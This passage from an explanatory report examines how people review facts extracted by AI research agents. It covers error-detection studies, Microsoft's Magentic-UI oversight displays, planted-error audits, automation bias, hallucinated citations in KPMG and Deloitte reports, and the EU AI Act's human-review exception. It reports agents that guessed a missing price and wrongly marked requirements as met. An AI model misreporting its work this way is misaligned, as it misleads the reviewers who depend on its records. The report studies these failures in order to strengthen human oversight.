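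The overlap is only partial, however. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. The 7 errors that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper, in one case a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

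Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to read them all to find the 71 that matched planted errors. A language model matched the comments to the errors, with only spot checks by hand, so the exact scores are uncertain.

There are two ways to look for errors that the checkers share. One is to give a checker both a claim and its opposite, such as "car trips fell" and "car trips did not fall". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* explains. The other is to check some of the facts that no system flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for a US food assistance programme. Even when the AI found every error it was assumed able to detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target,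 while adding ordinary review of other cases brought 27. The simulation relies on assumed detection rates, but the same limit applies to fact review, where even a better detector will miss the kinds of error it isn't able to recognise.

#### Low confidence

A pipeline can also send a person the facts a model is least sure about. This needs only one checker, but it misses errors the checker is confident about. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. Passing only the uncertain cases to a second judge therefore gained little.

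How the pipeline displays confidence also affects the reviewer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw how confident the AI was followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one way of displaying uncertainty made people check less. One participant didn't verify an answer because the tool seemed to have summarised "all key information".

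No single signal catches everything the others miss. A reviewer with time for 100 checks might start with every fact that supports a main conclusion, then check the disputed and low-confidence facts. The reviewer might keep about 20 checks for a random sample of the rest, because only that sample can show whether the signals are missing errors.

### Microsoft's tests of a better display

Reviewers might also find more errors if the software presented the agent's work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies at Microsoft with 28 people in total. Each study had 12 participants, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps with screenshots.

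In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

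For the third study, the team built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each one to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

The team reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual values vary) and corrected for small samples. The team treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

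| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident in their wrong judgement. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display. The small overall gain in accuracy came entirely from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, two with the old display and none with the new one.

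All of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The interval for speed runs from a large gain to a slight slowdown. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and that comparison uses just 11 missed errors per display, some of them missed by the same people. Because the study made several comparisons, one result like this could arise by chance. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had used agents before.

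When the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the new display marked it with a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks made people more confident, which is plausible. A "supported" label beside a fact record could have the same effect.

### Planting test errors

A pipeline can mix deliberately wrong facts into the list and count how many the reviewer catches, as DeepFact did. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and also finds 12 real ones. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, which implies 20 real errors in total, with 8 still in the list. But 20 planted errors is a small sample. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so about 3 to 19 real errors could remain. The planted facts also add an hour and 40 minutes of work, and the software has to remove them all before drafting starts.

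The estimate works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, replaced some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos with wrong ones and asked 12 experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts rejected 44 percent of the 26 planted errors and 10 percent of the sound ratings. They rejected only 29 percent of the planted ratings that were off by two points on a five-point scale, but 55 percent of those off by four. A test of only glaring errors would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. The errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all omissions, so some of the planted facts should be missing a condition or an interval.

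Planted errors may also help reviewers find real ones, by making errors seem less rare. Airports use this idea in software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the software's aims as making threats more frequent, giving screeners feedback and measuring their performance.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with students who searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. But the benefit depended on the planted targets closely matching the real ones. In another experiment, people became no better at finding an O when every planted target was a T. Eye tracking showed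 that people looked first at letters resembling the targets they had seen most often, which may explain this.

If the same holds for facts, planting only wrong numbers would train reviewers to check numbers but still miss overstated causal claims. However, searching for letters is very different from reading sources. Becker and colleagues also added one planted trial for every three real ones. At that rate, a list of 200 facts would need 67 planted errors, which would add more than five hours of review.

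### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also found automation bias. People who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave wrong answers more often than people who saw no suggestion. Adding the AI's written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect.

Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This seems to protect them from bad advice, but it can also make them ignore good advice. The EduPanel experts worked this way, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's ratings and reasons. Practice may account for some of the gain, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI. The experts revised only 17 percent of their ratings when the AI was right and 21 percent when its rating was a planted error.

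People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence had been lowest and 35.9 percent when it had been highest. That is reasonable if confident people are usually right, which is doubtful for fact checking because the DeepFact experts were confident and still missed many errors. When a reviewer and the AI disagree about an important fact, having the reviewer point to the words in the source that settle it is a better test than confidence.

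A stricter version has people do the extraction as well. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), human reviewers extracted 2,507 comparisons between AI and other scientific methods from published papers. A language model then checked the entries against the papers, and a person settled any disagreement. The team chose this order to avoid automation bias. It gives up most of the time that an AI extractor saves, so it is suited to reviewing only a handful of facts. For B, the reviewer could open the traffic study and write down the result and its interval before looking at the agent's record.

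### Showing the source passage beside the claim

The best evidence for any of these aids is about the source passage. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked out, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer without the article.

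The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant, at 85.7 percent with the PDF, 83.1 with the paragraphs and 80.8 with the explanation. But the groups made different mistakes, which the overall score hides. With 30 percent of the facts wrong, the catch rate follows approximately from the accuracy and the share of facts that people accepted:

*c* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

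The false-strike rate is calculated the same way. The last column of the table shows the results of applying both rates to the list of 200 facts with 20 errors.

| What people saw | Seconds per fact | Facts accepted | Catch rate | False-strike rate | Wrong share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 3.1% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 2.5% |
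| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 6.3% |

People who saw the paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more correct facts. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected a fact when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. People who saw the explanation were fastest but missed more than half of the errors, and they were just as confident as the others.

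For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with the explanation, and somewhat better than those with the paragraphs. A record should therefore show the passage first and keep the whole source one click away.

The result may not fully apply to expert reviewers. The participants had no stake in the facts, and the explanations came from a small model that was told to justify every answer, even wrong ones. The errors were also invented, and some were easy to spot, such as Canada in place of Scotland.

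Highlighting the relevant words can save reviewers time. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a language model's answers, and those who saw highlighted facts took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 seconds for those who didn't. The students were better at confirming correct answers than at recognising wrong ones, so highlighting may mainly speed up approval.

Reviewers may not act on evidence even when they can see it. *PaperTrail* set an AI's claims beside the claims and evidence in the source papers, and 26 researchers used both this display and ordinary citations while editing AI-written text. They trusted the AI less when they could see the evidence, but edited the text in much the same way. Many valued the detailed checks in principle but said they lacked the time, or found the display too slow and complicated.

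## When human review exists only on paper

Warning signals and better displays only help if someone does the review. An organisation can require its staff to check AI output and still publish false claims, and outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone checked. The public accounts of the three failures below don't show that a fact review took place, so we can't use them to estimate how often such reviews fail.

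### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service around the world. It included examples of banks, railways and health services that supposedly used AI agents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), GPTZero published an analysis of the report's errors on 12 June 2026. GPTZero sells tools that detect AI-written text and invented references, so it has a commercial interest in finding them.

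GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 of the report's citations. Five accurately cited a real source. Another 28 had a paraphrased title or a false element, such as the wrong author, and 12 were too vague to trace. The citations had no web addresses, so matching them to sources took some guesswork. GPTZero also counts a citation with a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination even when the source is real.

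The strongest evidence doesn't depend on GPTZero's software. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's federal railways and Britain's health service all disputed what KPMG's report said about their use of AI when the *Financial Times* asked them. Some errors are also clear from the sources. The report described a Japanese railway company using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the source it seems to cite is a 2019 press release that never mentions AI. The report also made a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in the source were people.

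GPTZero also judged whether the sources supported the report's claims, leaving out the 12 citations it couldn't trace. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real source, accurately cited | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. The numbers are small and rest on one company's judgement. Still, a reviewer who only confirmed that the sources existed and corrected their titles would have left in place many claims that their sources did not fully support.

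KPMG removed the report. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, a spokesperson says that the firm is reviewing the circumstances and expects staff to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". This statement describes the firm's rule without showing whether staff followed it for this report. GPTZero suspects, based on the errors, that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations, claims or sources. Which AI system KPMG used, and for how much of the work, is also unconfirmed.

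One error should have been easy to catch inside the firm. The report cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55 percent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while a KPMG survey published the same month put the figure at 71 percent. The two figures may have come from different surveys, but the discrepancy would have given a reviewer reason to ask.

The withdrawal came too late to contain the errors. City AM reports that trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated claims from the report, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them. A research agent could now extract one of these claims from the newspaper, with a genuine passage and a working link, and a reviewer who checked only the newspaper would approve it.

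### A refund in Australia and a correction in Washington

In October 2025, Deloitte, another large consulting firm, repaid the Australian government part of its fee for a report on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and the corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. The department that commissioned the work said the report's recommendations were unchanged.

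Unchanged recommendations are less reassuring than they sound, because they may have other evidence behind them, or nobody may have reconsidered them after the references were removed. To tell which, a reader would need the links between fact records, which show what each recommendation was based on.

The US government had a similar problem in May 2025, when the White House published a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again commission. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited works didn't appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as an author of one of them, said she hadn't written it. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", although citing a study that nobody wrote is not a formatting error. Officials issued a corrected version without confirming that AI had been used.

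In all three cases, outsiders publicised the errors after publication. City AM lists more cases from 2026, including a study of loyalty programmes that the accounting firm EY withdrew and a court filing for which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge. These failures became public partly because an outsider can easily expose an invented source by searching for its title and finding nothing. A report that cited the real traffic study but dropped its confidence interval would probably have attracted no attention.

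### What people say about their own checking

In one US survey, about 75 percent of respondents said they check AI output at least sometimes. That figure includes people who check one answer in ten, and because it is self-reported, it may overstate how much people check. It also doesn't show how they check, and someone who rereads a paragraph to see whether it sounds right may well count that as checking.

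*GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in research papers, found that 23 of 30 peer reviewers (76.7 percent) did not thoroughly check references. Even if those 30 were typical of reviewers, the true share could be from about 59 to 88 percent (95% interval). Peer reviewers may reasonably spend their time on a paper's methods and argument instead, but an author or editor who assumes that reviewers have thoroughly checked the references will often be wrong.

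The same misunderstanding can arise in a research pipeline. The person who approves the facts may expect an editor to read the draft, while the editor sees "human-reviewed" on the file and assumes someone has already read it. Nobody then reads the final text, even though both people followed the process as they understood it.

### When EU law requires a label

In the European Union, whether a person has reviewed a text now has legal consequences. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. If AI generated or altered the text, the organisation must disclose this, unless two conditions are both met:

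1. The text has undergone human review or editorial control.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include public services and environmental protection, and the guidelines give the example of an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The rule would therefore apply if a local newspaper published an agent's report on the free buses. It would not apply if only the user who asked for the report could read it, or if a company shared it only on its internal network.

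Human review means one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the content, and they must at least check the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its accuracy and the trustworthiness of its sources.

The Commission also lists what doesn't count as human review: spell-checking, automated review, approval without engaging with the substance, and simply having an editorial policy. In one of its examples, an AI system writes articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor then makes a superficial grammar check, so the articles need a label.

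By this standard, KPMG's statement that it expects human oversight would not be enough, because it only describes a policy. But KPMG published its report before the rule applied, and the Commission doesn't require labels on texts published before then.

Editorial responsibility is separate from review. Whoever holds it is ultimately legally responsible for the publication, including the review, and should be easy for the public to identify and contact. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it, but software, including the agent that wrote the text, can't. Someone who approves fact records for a newspaper doesn't become responsible for the article just by doing so, but the newspaper can hold that responsibility.

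The guidelines have probably been formally adopted, but this is not certain. In the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved only their content. Formal adoption was to follow once all language versions were available, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted. It offers them in every official EU language except Romanian and gives no separate date for formal adoption.

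Publishers can't wait for an answer, because Article 50(4) applies either way. The guidelines are not binding even after adoption, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### What a publisher has to document

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, explains how publishers can show that they meet the conditions. Media companies that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other publishers that sign the code must have a policy that includes at least the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and an overview of the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication.

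The code does not require signatories to document the review of each text, though they may record additional information about it. A publisher could therefore meet the documentation requirement without being able to show who read a particular article, when, or what they changed.

Signing the code has advantages. The European Commission says in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, that both it and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have assessed the code as adequate. Publishers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

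### Would an approved list of facts be enough?

Suppose a knowledgeable reviewer checks every fact about the free buses, restores the interval in B and approves the list. The drafting model writes the article, and the newspaper publishes it without anyone reading it. Someone at the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. Does the article need a label?

Under the guidelines, a report that AI drafts from a reviewed list of facts almost certainly doesn't qualify for the human review exception. The law requires review of the text itself, and the reviewer saw only the list. The Commission also says that if AI modifies, supplements or reformulates content after an editor signs off, the result counts as AI-generated, and that any substantive change by AI voids the exception. Even if approving the list counted as a sign-off, the drafting model would then reformulate the facts and add connections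 between them.

The rule makes sense here because a drafting model can add its own errors after approval, as the agents did in Hirsch and colleagues' tests.

The newspaper could reply that the guidelines call for a review of the content's substance, and that the substance of a factual article is its facts. This argument is stronger the less the model adds. If ordinary software pasted the approved sentences into a fixed template, a person would have read every sentence and no AI would have changed anything afterwards. That article might well qualify, although nobody would have judged the overall impression it gives. But a drafting model also chooses which facts to lead with, which to leave out and what to conclude from them, and those choices are part of the substance too.

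The table shows how the guidelines apply to several ways of working, assuming in each case that someone holds editorial responsibility and that the reviewers know the subject.

| What happens before publication | Is a label needed? |
|---|---|
| A person approves the facts, AI writes the text and nobody reads it | Yes |
| A person approves the facts, AI writes the text and a person corrects the spelling | Yes |
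| AI writes the text, and a person checks its facts and substance | No |
| A person approves the facts, AI writes the text, and a person checks it against the approved records | No |
| The same, but AI rewrites the summary after the final check | Yes, unless a person reviews the new version |
| The same, but AI corrects only typing errors after the final check | Probably not |

The last row is uncertain because the Commission doesn't define a "substantive" intervention in its discussion of review. Correcting a typo seems harmless, but a tool that "improves clarity" could turn "the data are compatible with no fall" into "car trips barely fell". A publisher could have the software store a digital fingerprint of the version the editor approved and stop publication if the final text doesn't match.

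Fact review is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the exception. It can still make the final check faster and more thorough, because the editor can compare each sentence with a record that someone has already checked against its source. Without the records, the editor has to go back to the sources or trust the draft.

The newspaper also has the simpler option of publishing the unread article with a label. Article 50(4) requires it to disclose that AI produced the text but does not require the text to be accurate, so readers cannot tell from the label whether the claims are right. An article without a label may also have been written entirely by AI, as long as a person reviewed it and someone took responsibility for it.

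### Does the exception reward nominal review?

A publisher who expects readers to distrust an AI label has a reason to claim the exception, and the easiest way to claim it is to have someone click "approve". Checking a list of 200 facts can take two working days, while approving it unread takes a few minutes. Readers can't tell whether anyone checked the facts, because the article carries no label either way.

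Regulators can't learn much from the required documentation either. A regulator who asks for a signatory's policy will see the responsible editor's name and a description of procedures and staff. Both could be accurate even if the editor never opened the article. On this view, the exception creates a market for signatures and makes human review look more common than it is.

Under the guidelines, clicking "approve" without examining the substance of a text doesn't count as reviewing it, so an unlabelled article approved this way breaks the rule even if the publisher's policy looks good. The publisher risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The person responsible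 also has more to lose if the public can identify them.

There are also good reasons not to demand a record of every review. Small publishers would have to spend time on paperwork that they could spend on checking. Detailed records of editorial work could also expose a journalist's confidential sources, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that the commitment must not affect source protection or editorial independence.

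The reply is convincing about what the rule means but less so about enforcement. A regulator can reasonably doubt that a knowledgeable person examined a report with dozens of faulty citations. But a regulator can infer very little from a missing confidence interval, because even careful reviewers miss many errors, as the DeepFact experts did. So neither an error in a published article nor a lack of obvious errors proves whether the review was real.

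An honest publisher therefore has its own reason to keep better records than the code requires. A pipeline with fact records can do this with little extra work, since each record already holds the source passage, the verdict and the reviewer's name. If the software also stored the time of each verdict, an auditor could see, for example, that someone had approved 200 facts in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, which is too little time to compare a claim with its passage.

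Time stamps are easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it. Corrections are harder to fake, especially if the reviewer had to point to the words in the source that justified each one. But a list with no corrections may have had no errors, so the most informative record is how many planted errors the reviewer caught. Someone who approved all 20 planted errors was not checking in any useful sense.
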